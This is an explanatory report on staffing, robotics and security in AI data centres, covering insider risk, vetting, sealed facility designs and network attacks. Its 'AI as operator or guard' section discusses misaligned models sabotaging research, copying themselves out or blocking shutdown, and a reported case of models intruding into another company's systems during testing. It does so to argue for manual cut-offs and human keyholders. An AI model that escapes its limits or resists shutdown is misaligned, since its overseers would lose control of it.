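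Machines that move racks are further along. TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* describes an earlier test of motorised carts that carry loaded racks weighing up to 1,500 kilograms, which could prevent injuries to staff. According to Sheera, such machines are now in use at Meta sites in Iowa and Virginia. Meta also has robots that track inventory, but they struggle with corners and loose cables, and their greyscale cameras can't distinguish green warning lights from red ones. People still have to open doors for some robots and guide them between buildings.

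Microsoft's research robots handle optical transceivers, the small plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light, and clean the ends of fibre-optic cables. Google has described robots that destroy old hard drives, but has published little about robots that repair running equipment. Destroying a drive is much easier to automate than repair, because the robot doesn't have to avoid damaging the drive.

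Robots have worked reliably for decades in tape libraries, which store backup data on cartridges. The cartridges are identical, each sits in a known slot, and the manufacturer designed the gripper to fit them. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) similarly argues that robots could swap server parts far more easily in racks designed for the purpose than in a hall with many kinds of equipment. According to the article, patrols, leak detection and temperature mapping are feasible now, but cabling, part swaps and cleaning are still difficult. A trade journalist wrote it partly with AI, but the assessment agrees with what Meta's workers described.

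### Software that runs the cooling and power

Automation is much more advanced in work that doesn't require anyone to handle equipment. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings to staff. By 2018 a new version was changing the settings itself. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones within safety limits. The ordinary control system checked each instruction before carrying it out, and staff could take back control at any time. Google reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average.

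Most operators would not go that far. Donnellan and colleagues asked which decisions they would let a properly trained AI system make:

| Use of AI | Operators who would allow it |
|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data or ranking alarms | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% |
| Adjusting equipment, such as cooling settings, within fixed ranges | 31% |
| Changing the configuration of power and cooling equipment | 16% |
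| None | 9% |

The question did not specify what kind of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that reports about consumer chatbots influenced the answers. Even so, the pattern makes sense, because a person may catch the mistake if software ranks an alarm wrongly, but the servers lose power immediately if it opens the wrong breaker.

Some power-system operations, such as switching to backup power, have long been automated without AI. The backup equipment is also a common cause of outages. In another 2026 Uptime survey, respondents blamed UPS failures for 39% of power-related outages, transfer switches for 34% and generators for 28% (some outages had more than one cause). Software can usually report that a switch has jammed, but an electrician has to free it.

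Software can also reduce the demand for power. In 2025 Google agreed with two American utilities to cut the electricity used by some of its AI work when the grid is under strain. No one needs to be on site for this, because the computers do less work or postpone it.

### From remote monitoring to lights-out facilities

Staff elsewhere already routinely monitor equipment, restart servers and change settings, while people on site do the physical work. Lightcast found that 10.2% of advertisements for data centre technicians and engineers in 2025 were for remote jobs, up from 6.7% in 2022. IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers* cites slightly different Lightcast figures, 11% in 2025 and 6% in 2024. By either count, about nine in ten of the jobs advertised in 2025 were still on site.

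Remote monitoring can also change who works on site. Two Meta workers told WIRED that the company was developing software that would let it hire less skilled staff to follow instructions from AI. A site could then have nearly as many staff as before but much less expertise.

The evidence for large data centres shows robots in regular use for only a few tasks, such as moving racks, and on trial for repairs, all under human supervision. Data Center Frontier expects robots to do basic work on servers and cables between early 2028 and early 2030, first by remote control and later with some independence. Meta is already testing robots on such tasks, so this work may start before 2028, but robots can be tested long before they are dependable enough for regular use.

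Some sites are staffed only by scheduled visits, as phone companies' small equipment rooms have been for decades. For a large AI site, waiting for the next visit might cost less than expected. Suppose each server needs one physical repair a year. With weekly visits, a broken server waits three and a half days on average, so about 1% of servers are idle at any time. On a gigawatt campus, that costs about $85 million a year. Monthly visits would leave about 4% idle and cost $350 million. Weekly visits would therefore be affordable if every fault stopped only one server. But coolant leaks, and network faults that halt thousands of chips, can't wait for the next visit. An operator would need engineers close enough to come at short notice and enough spare equipment to keep going until they arrived.

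Natick is the closest thing to a successful test of a lights-out facility, but it had fewer than 900 servers and no one had to upgrade them. No operator has publicly shown a large AI data centre running without people, and Forrester does not consider this the industry's immediate goal.

Dexterity is the most obvious obstacle. A cable bends differently each time a robot picks it up, and the robot has to reach it without disturbing nearby cables. Liquid cooling makes the work harder, because removing a server can mean disconnecting hoses as well as wires, and a poor connection may leak onto expensive equipment. Standard racks with every part in a fixed position would help, but they are easiest to introduce in new buildings, and more than a quarter of the operators in Uptime's survey work in data centres over 15 years old.

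Robots also have to be extremely reliable. Forrester cites a common target of 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Suppose an operator will accept at most one damaging mistake in 10,000 repairs. To be 95% confident that a robot meets this standard, the operator needs to see about 30,000 repairs in a row without one. At 50 repairs a day, this would take 600 days, and the operator might have to start again after a major change to the racks or the software. A company with many identical sites could pool its results and finish much sooner, which gives the largest operators an advantage.

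Even if robots could do all the maintenance, people would still be needed to build and refit data centres. Fortune's *Inside today’s AI data centers* (2026) describes campuses that companies plan to build in phases over decades, and older data centres that need refitting for AI. Both repeatedly bring in large numbers of short-term workers, so a data hall that needs nobody for three years might then need several hundred electricians and pipefitters at once.

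## Does removing people make a data centre more secure?

Keeping people out of a data hall reduces the risk from insiders, but it can make the site easier to attack over a network and harder to repair. Whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks depends on the likely attacker and on what replaces the people. A sealed hall whose software never changes has different weaknesses from one where engineers control robots from another country.

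### The case for removing people

When fewer people have access to a data centre, criminals and foreign governments have fewer people to bribe or threaten and fewer chances to plant someone there. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, some states use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get their own people hired for remote IT jobs, and ordinary background checks may not catch them. A data centre technician has to work in person, which makes a false identity harder to maintain, but a criminal or foreign government can also try to recruit someone who has worked on the site for years.

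Shared data centres are particularly exposed. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) estimate that these sites make up more than 90% of the world's public data centres and hold about a fifth of all computing capacity. Short-term local contractors often swap the servers, and Shah and Feldman argue that a contractor could plant a listening device or fit an altered part. They cite no case of this happening, but successful tampering would be hard to notice, so the lack of cases is only mildly reassuring.

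Physical access matters because the security features of AI chips mostly don't protect against it. Some chips can hide a model from other software on the same server, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats these features are meant to stop. Chip makers therefore don't promise protection against a technician alone with an open server. Encryption doesn't prevent sabotage either, since someone can wreck a server without reading what is on it.

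An empty room is also easier to monitor. A motion sensor is nearly useless in a data hall where a dozen technicians work, but if nobody should be inside, every movement justifies an alarm. The alarm still has to come early enough for the response force to arrive in time, so monitoring works best with a strong door.

### What insiders have done

Few insider cases involve a data hall. Information Age's *Double trouble* describes twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who worked for a Washington company with US government clients. The company fired both by video call and cut off Sohaib's access to its network, but not Muneeb's. In the next 56 minutes, Muneeb deleted about 96 government databases. Removing people from the data hall would have made no difference, because he deleted the databases remotely. Better vetting might have helped, since both brothers had been convicted in 2015 of conspiring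 to commit fraud and to access computers illegally, and Sohaib had once tried to hide a device for intercepting wireless traffic inside a wall at the State Department.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), a team that searches for such devices found it on 30 September. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) adds that he was not authorised to enter the room, and that cameras had recorded him near it on several days. These are allegations, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken model weights. If they are true, the target was what people said in meetings. RAND notes that research ideas exist in people's heads and conversations, so removing staff from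 a data hall does little to protect those ideas.

In August 2014 someone deliberately damaged the main turbine of Doel 4, a reactor at a Belgian nuclear plant, and the reactor stayed shut for more than four months. Suspicion fell on people with legitimate access, so having fewer staff might have prevented the sabotage, but investigators have never publicly identified the culprit. The turbine was outside the reactor's nuclear systems, just as a data centre's chillers are outside its data halls.

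Three cases are too few to show how often insiders act, but they suggest that an operator should count everyone who can reach the systems over a network, as well as everyone with a badge.

### Vetting, escorts and two-person integrity

An operator can also make the remaining staff more trustworthy, or at least watch them more closely. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews applicants and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

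Inside a Red Zone, the escort must come from the fifth level, and the company has to log everything the visitor does. Two authorised people must also be present at all times, a rule known as two-person integrity.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They call private vetting "inherently limited", because the law restricts which sources a company can consult. One of their main open questions is whether SL5 needs the government's help with vetting. They are also unsure how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they want.

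Even good vetting flags many more honest people than foreign agents when agents are rare. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 works for a foreign government, and vetting flags 80% of these agents and 5% of honest applicants. Out of 10,000 applicants, it flags eight agents and about 500 honest people, and misses two agents. A company filling 20 jobs could reject everyone flagged, but one that needs 1,000 electricians by the spring probably couldn't, so vetting works better when a company needs fewer people.

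The escort rules limit how far an operator can cut its staff. A technician's position, like a guard post, takes four to five full-time workers to fill around the clock, so a staff of 20 puts about four people on duty at a time. If each vendor visit occupies two of them, the site can handle only two visits at once. After a serious fault, several vendors might need to work in different rooms on the same night.

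Two-person integrity can also slow an emergency response. In a passage quoted in the SL5 draft, NIST's catalogue of controls advises organisations to consider this risk where safety requires immediate action. An engineer who sees a coolant leak should be able to go in alone while the control room watches on camera, and somebody should review the recording afterwards.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 people have access to a data hall, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deliberately causing serious harm in any year. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published a reliable rate. If people act independently, the chance that at least one of n people acts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each person. This gives 1.98% a year for 200 people and 0.20% for 20.

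Removing 180 people therefore lowers the risk by 1.78 percentage points. If the robots and control systems that replace them add more risk than that, and the harm would be equally bad, the operator has made the site less secure. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

| People with access | Chance that at least one acts in a year |
|---|---|
| 200 staff | 1.98% |
| 20 staff | 0.20% |
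| 20 staff, and 300 contractors for one month | 0.45% |
| 20 staff, and 100 vendor employees with remote access | 1.19% |
| 20 staff, each ten times as likely to act | 1.98% |

The contractors in the third row, electricians and pipefitters who might refit an otherwise empty hall, add more risk in one month than the permanent staff do all year. In the fourth row, a remote login is assumed to be as dangerous as a badge, which could overstate or understate the risk depending on what the login controls. Either way, an operator that replaces technicians with vendors' engineers may lose more than half of the security gain.

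The last row matters if the attacker is an intelligence service. If a tenth as many people have access, a service determined to recruit one of them can put ten times as much effort into each. If that makes each person ten times as likely to act, the gain from cutting access disappears. But the operator can also spend ten times as much per person on vetting and pay. Cutting access probably helps most against people who act on their own initiative, such as an angry technician.

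Severity can change the answer even more. Suppose a technician with a grudge would do $20 million of damage, while a hacker who took over the cooling could do $2 billion, 100 times as much. Automation then loses its advantage if it adds only 0.018 percentage points of risk a year, or about 1 in 5,600. An operator would find it very hard to show that its control systems are that safe. The example also considers only one site. A bad technician usually harms one site, but a flaw in a robot's software could affect every site that uses it on the same day.

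Collusion makes the simple calculation less reliable. If a harmful act takes two people, the chance that the staff includes at least two willing people is roughly 1 in 5,000 with 200 staff and 1 in 500,000 with 20. This is a hundredfold improvement, but it assumes that people decide independently, which the Akhter brothers did not. NIST suggests rotating duties so that the same two people don't always work together. A small staff makes rotation harder, since 20 people can form 190 pairs but a shift of four can form only six.

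Removing people also removes witnesses who might have reported a dangerous colleague. In the example, this loss would cancel the gain only if witnesses had been stopping about 90% of insiders before they did any harm, which is implausible given the results of covert tests on guards. But the example leaves out the intruders, leaks and suspicious deliveries that witnesses also notice.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

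RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, is the most detailed proposal for restricting access. It proposes a Security Level 5 facility built only for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, joined in places by data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended.

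RAND says companies could build such a facility today with proven technologies, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. Each component may well be ready, but only a working prototype can show whether the whole facility is practical to run.

Comer and Young (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* about how to protect an AI data centre from a hostile state. They started with the losses the owner most wants to avoid, then cut every step and feature the site could do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, strict limits on what may be brought in, and a "minimal on-site presence". The owner has to accept a service that is sometimes slow or unavailable. Comer and Young think adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has only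 "limited upside".

Both designs remove people mainly by removing their reasons to go in. For example, nobody has to go in to update software that never changes. Most automation keeps all the tasks and gives them to robots and remote engineers. A site with few staff and no network connection has a much smaller attack surface (the set of places where an attacker could get in) than a site with few staff and hundreds of remote logins. The worked example's 1.78 percentage points are easiest to keep at the site with no network connection.

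Fixed software would make work nearly impossible for researchers who train models, because they change their code all the time. The SL5 draft has to allow for these changes because its main intended user is an AI company that is close to automating its own research. RAND's design would also frustrate customers who want new features every month. It seems best suited to a government that wants one trusted model to keep working for years without leaking.

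### What a network intruder gains

A hacker who gets into an ordinary staffed data centre can already do a lot of damage. Digital Realty, a data centre company, notes that card readers and security cameras are now on the network, so physical security depends on cybersecurity. Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) discusses threats to this controller separately. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that someone who compromises this management layer could spread the damage across a whole cluster, and recommends giving the layer the strictest protection of any network on the site.

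All this is true whether or not anyone works in the building, but automation adds the ability to move things. A hacked robot built to swap cables can pull one out, which a hacked camera can't do. Sergiu Rezmives, who designs physical security for large data centres, argued in a 2026 article for the cybersecurity association ISC2 that robots and automated systems can make physical changes faster than staff can respond on foot. RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) describes each new device as a possible inadvertent insider, especially where it connects old systems to new ones.

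It is unclear how likely such an attack is. *SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid robot security, lists 39 documented attacks and 35 defences, and warns that a breach may have immediate physical consequences. The count mainly reflects what researchers have tried, and most data centre robots are arms and carts, not humanoids. Nobody has publicly reported a saboteur using a robot inside a data centre, but very few data centres have robots that could do much harm.

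Using robots also creates new insiders. Built In's *Why Physical Security Gaps Are a Threat to AI* includes robotics engineers and outside contractors among the people who now have access. A robot's manufacturer may want to diagnose faults and install updates remotely, which would let its staff reach a machine inside the building without passing the fence. Uptime Institute's *Reassessing data center security* (2021) listed remote monitoring and automation among the sources of new security problems before anyone was testing repair robots on AI racks.

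People on site can limit the damage from a network attack because they can operate equipment by hand. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours, largely by going to the substations and switching it back on manually. At a lights-out facility, a similar attack might continue until somebody drove there and got through the doors, which the hackers might also control.

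An operator can reduce these risks by limiting what each machine can do. A robot can run on rails that reach only one aisle, have a mechanical limit on its force, and receive power only during a scheduled job. Vendors can have access for an hour at a time, after someone at the site approves it. These measures slow repairs, so an operator that buys robots for speed will be tempted to relax them.

### Fewer eyes and fading skills

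Rezmives lists other risks of having fewer people. When technicians are short of time, fewer of them inspect new equipment, and tampered or counterfeit hardware may get through. Temporary power and cooling connections stay in place longer than planned. Contractors in a rush hire subcontractors, who hire more subcontractors, and nobody checks them properly.

Rezmives writes from experience but gives no figures. His complaint is mostly about sites with too few people for the work, so it applies less to a hall that needs very little work. An operator could take people out of such a hall and have some of them inspect deliveries at the loading bay, where they might catch more tampered hardware than before. An operator that simply cuts jobs to save money should expect the problems he describes.

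Colleagues can also notice that someone is in trouble. NIST reports compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow visible problems at work, such as persistent resentment or conflicts with other staff. NPSA recommends a confidential way to report concerns about anyone with access, including contractors and managers. Remote engineers who have never met are less likely to notice such problems, although people in a small team on one site may know each other better than those in a large one.

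The people who remain may lose the skills they need in an emergency. In *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands*, a briefing for the Uptime Institute, Weinschenk (2026) reports that staff at some data centres concentrated so hard on scanning QR codes during inspections that they missed visible leaks of fuel and coolant. Others overlooked batteries that had started to bulge and smell. Some of these faults barely register on sensors, so software would probably have missed them too.

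The other evidence comes from different jobs. In one medical study that Weinschenk cites, doctors who had been using AI became significantly worse over three months at finding abnormalities without it. In an aviation study, pilots who trusted AI more were slower to override it, even when a collision was possible. Weinschenk acknowledges that there is little direct research on data centres, but the effect is plausible there too, because an engineer who never restarts a cooling system by hand will probably be slow to do it in an emergency.

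Her main remedy is to keep holding manual drills for everyone, whatever their job or skill level. At a lights-out facility this conflicts with the aim of keeping people out, since engineers can't learn their way around a building they never enter. Practising on a replica of the equipment elsewhere would help, as would a few drills a year inside the real hall, with people working in pairs.

### Repairs, and whether an empty building is easier to attack

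After a fire or an explosion, robots may be the first things to stop working, because they need power, a network and clear floors. People can work by torchlight, judge whether a wet server is worth saving and improvise with parts from another building. An operator that removes its technicians therefore needs an emergency repair contract with vetted people who have practised on the site. If several sites are hit in the same week, they may all be waiting for the same contractors.

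However, removing staff from the building protects them from being killed in an attack on it. For a site within reach of a war, this may be the best reason to remove them. Staff can restart equipment from a shelter or another city, and return when the attack is over.

An empty building may also be a more tempting target, because destroying it carries less political risk for the attacker. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A government could show similar restraint after an attack on a data centre with nobody inside. The rule of proportionality in the law of war also makes an attack easier to justify when it is unlikely to kill civilians.

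Having people inside a data centre probably does little to deter an attack, at least in wartime. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf without any apparent concern about who was working there. In peacetime, a state that wanted to delay a rival's AI project without starting a war might care more about killing staff. Even then, keeping technicians in a building so that an enemy will hesitate to bomb it would amount to using them as human shields. The owner should decide how many people work inside for other reasons, and leave deterrence to governments.

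### AI as operator or guard

An operator that removes people may let AI make some of the decisions those people made. An AI system that controlled the cooling, the doors and the robots would have more access than almost any employee. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, as a distinct form of insider threat, because such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the data centre. They expect many of the defences against hostile states to help against misaligned models too, but their first draft contains no measures specific to them.

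Martin and Mercer (2025) argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* that some methods for managing human insiders could also work for AI. Several carry over fairly easily. A company can give a new system very little access at first, require a second approval for dangerous actions and withdraw access when a job is finished. Other methods don't carry over, such as the threat of prison, which won't deter a model. Two-person integrity also works poorly when the second approver is a copy of the same model, because the copy may well share the first one's mistakes or aims.

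There is some evidence that models can get past the limits their developers set. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that, during testing, its models had intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those models were not running a building, so the incident does not show how often an AI operator would misuse doors or pumps, but it is a good reason not to assume that software restrictions alone will hold.

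A more ordinary danger is that people follow bad advice from AI tools. Weinschenk describes an Amazon engineer who followed an AI tool's inaccurate guidance in March 2026 without checking it and contributed to an outage. The tool could cause harm without any access of its own because the engineer had access and trusted it.

These risks are the main argument for letting people cut the power and open the doors by hand, without using any software the AI can reach. If an AI controls the building that houses its own servers, it might otherwise be able to block anyone trying to shut it down. A cut-off has to include the batteries and generators as well as the grid supply. It also can't stop copies of the model running elsewhere, so it works best for a model that exists in only one place.

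A power cut-off also has risks, because staff could trigger it on a false alarm and a saboteur could trigger it deliberately. Stopping a gigawatt campus for 12 hours would cost nearly $12 million at the hourly figure used earlier. Requiring two people from different teams to operate the switch together reduces both risks, though it adds some delay. For a fire or an electrocution, the site needs smaller local switches that one person can use immediately.

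Another argument for human guards is that they can refuse an unlawful order. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, which helped defeat the coup. If someone illegally seized control of a company or a government and wanted to use its AI systems, human guards might refuse to let them in. A developer could train an automated guard to refuse certain orders, but whoever controlled its software could retrain it to obey.

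An obvious objection to relying on human guards is that they are slow, tired and open to bribery. Guards at federal buildings missed about half of the hidden items in covert tests, so relying on similar guards to stop a coup would be optimistic. Guards may not know whether an order is lawful, and they can refuse lawful orders too. Most contract guards would also expect to lose their jobs for disobeying.

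This reply is convincing for ordinary guarding, but the power to refuse doesn't require many people or quick reactions. A few people, ideally with different employers, could hold the keys to the data hall and the cut-off while software does nearly everything else. The AI could raise alarms and refuse entry to strangers, but it could not lock the keyholders out or keep anyone in.

### Mixed designs

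Most operators don't have to choose between a full staff and an empty building. The table compares four arrangements, which an operator can combine.

| Arrangement | Attackers it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staffing throughout | Hackers who disrupt power or cooling | Many possible insiders |
| Guards and engineers outside the data hall, very few people inside | Thieves, activists and armed intruders | Guards may not know what is happening inside |
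| Nobody inside except pairs on scheduled visits | Intelligence services that recruit insiders | Slow repairs |
| Manual controls that work without the network | Hackers and misaligned AI | An insider could misuse them |

Keeping people outside the data hall is the easiest change to make. Guards can stop intruders without having access to the racks, and engineers can maintain the chillers and generators without entering the hall. That leaves few enough people near the model to vet thoroughly. But guards and engineers outside the hall can still sabotage the power and cooling, so this measure protects secrecy better than it prevents outages. If outages are the main concern, the operator should apply two-person integrity to the plant rooms as well.

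Scheduled visits in pairs improve security further. If two technicians each spend eight hours a week in the hall, that is 16 person-hours, compared with about 2,000 if a dozen people are there at all times. The operator can search both technicians, record everything they do and choose the pair at random at the last minute. A pool of six technicians has 15 possible pairs, so if an intelligence service had recruited two of them, the chance of both being sent on any one visit would be 1 in 15. Over 15 weekly visits, though, the chance of this happening at least once rises to about 64%, so random pairing mainly delays a patient attacker.

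Weekly visits suit finished models that can tolerate some downtime, like those in RAND's design, much better than they suit a large training run. Keeping four technicians on duty around the clock for a training run takes about 20 people and costs $2 million a year at the salary assumed earlier. On a gigawatt campus, the technicians pay for themselves if they prevent a little over two hours of complete stoppage a year.

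Independent manual controls are worth having in every arrangement. They can include valves and breakers that a person can operate without the network, door locks with a mechanical key, and gauges that show the real temperature even if a hacker has falsified the reading on the screen. They cost little in a new building, but they are useless if nobody can reach them in time or remembers how they work. A site that relies on them needs trained people within minutes of the equipment, and the equipment needs to be behind a locked door that takes two of those people to open.

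Before removing anyone permanently, an operator could close one data hall to routine entry for three months while keeping its technicians on standby outside. Each time someone had to go in, control room staff would record why, how long the job took, and whether a robot or a remote engineer could have done it. The operator could also stage a network failure during the trial and measure how long the technicians took to restore the cooling by hand.
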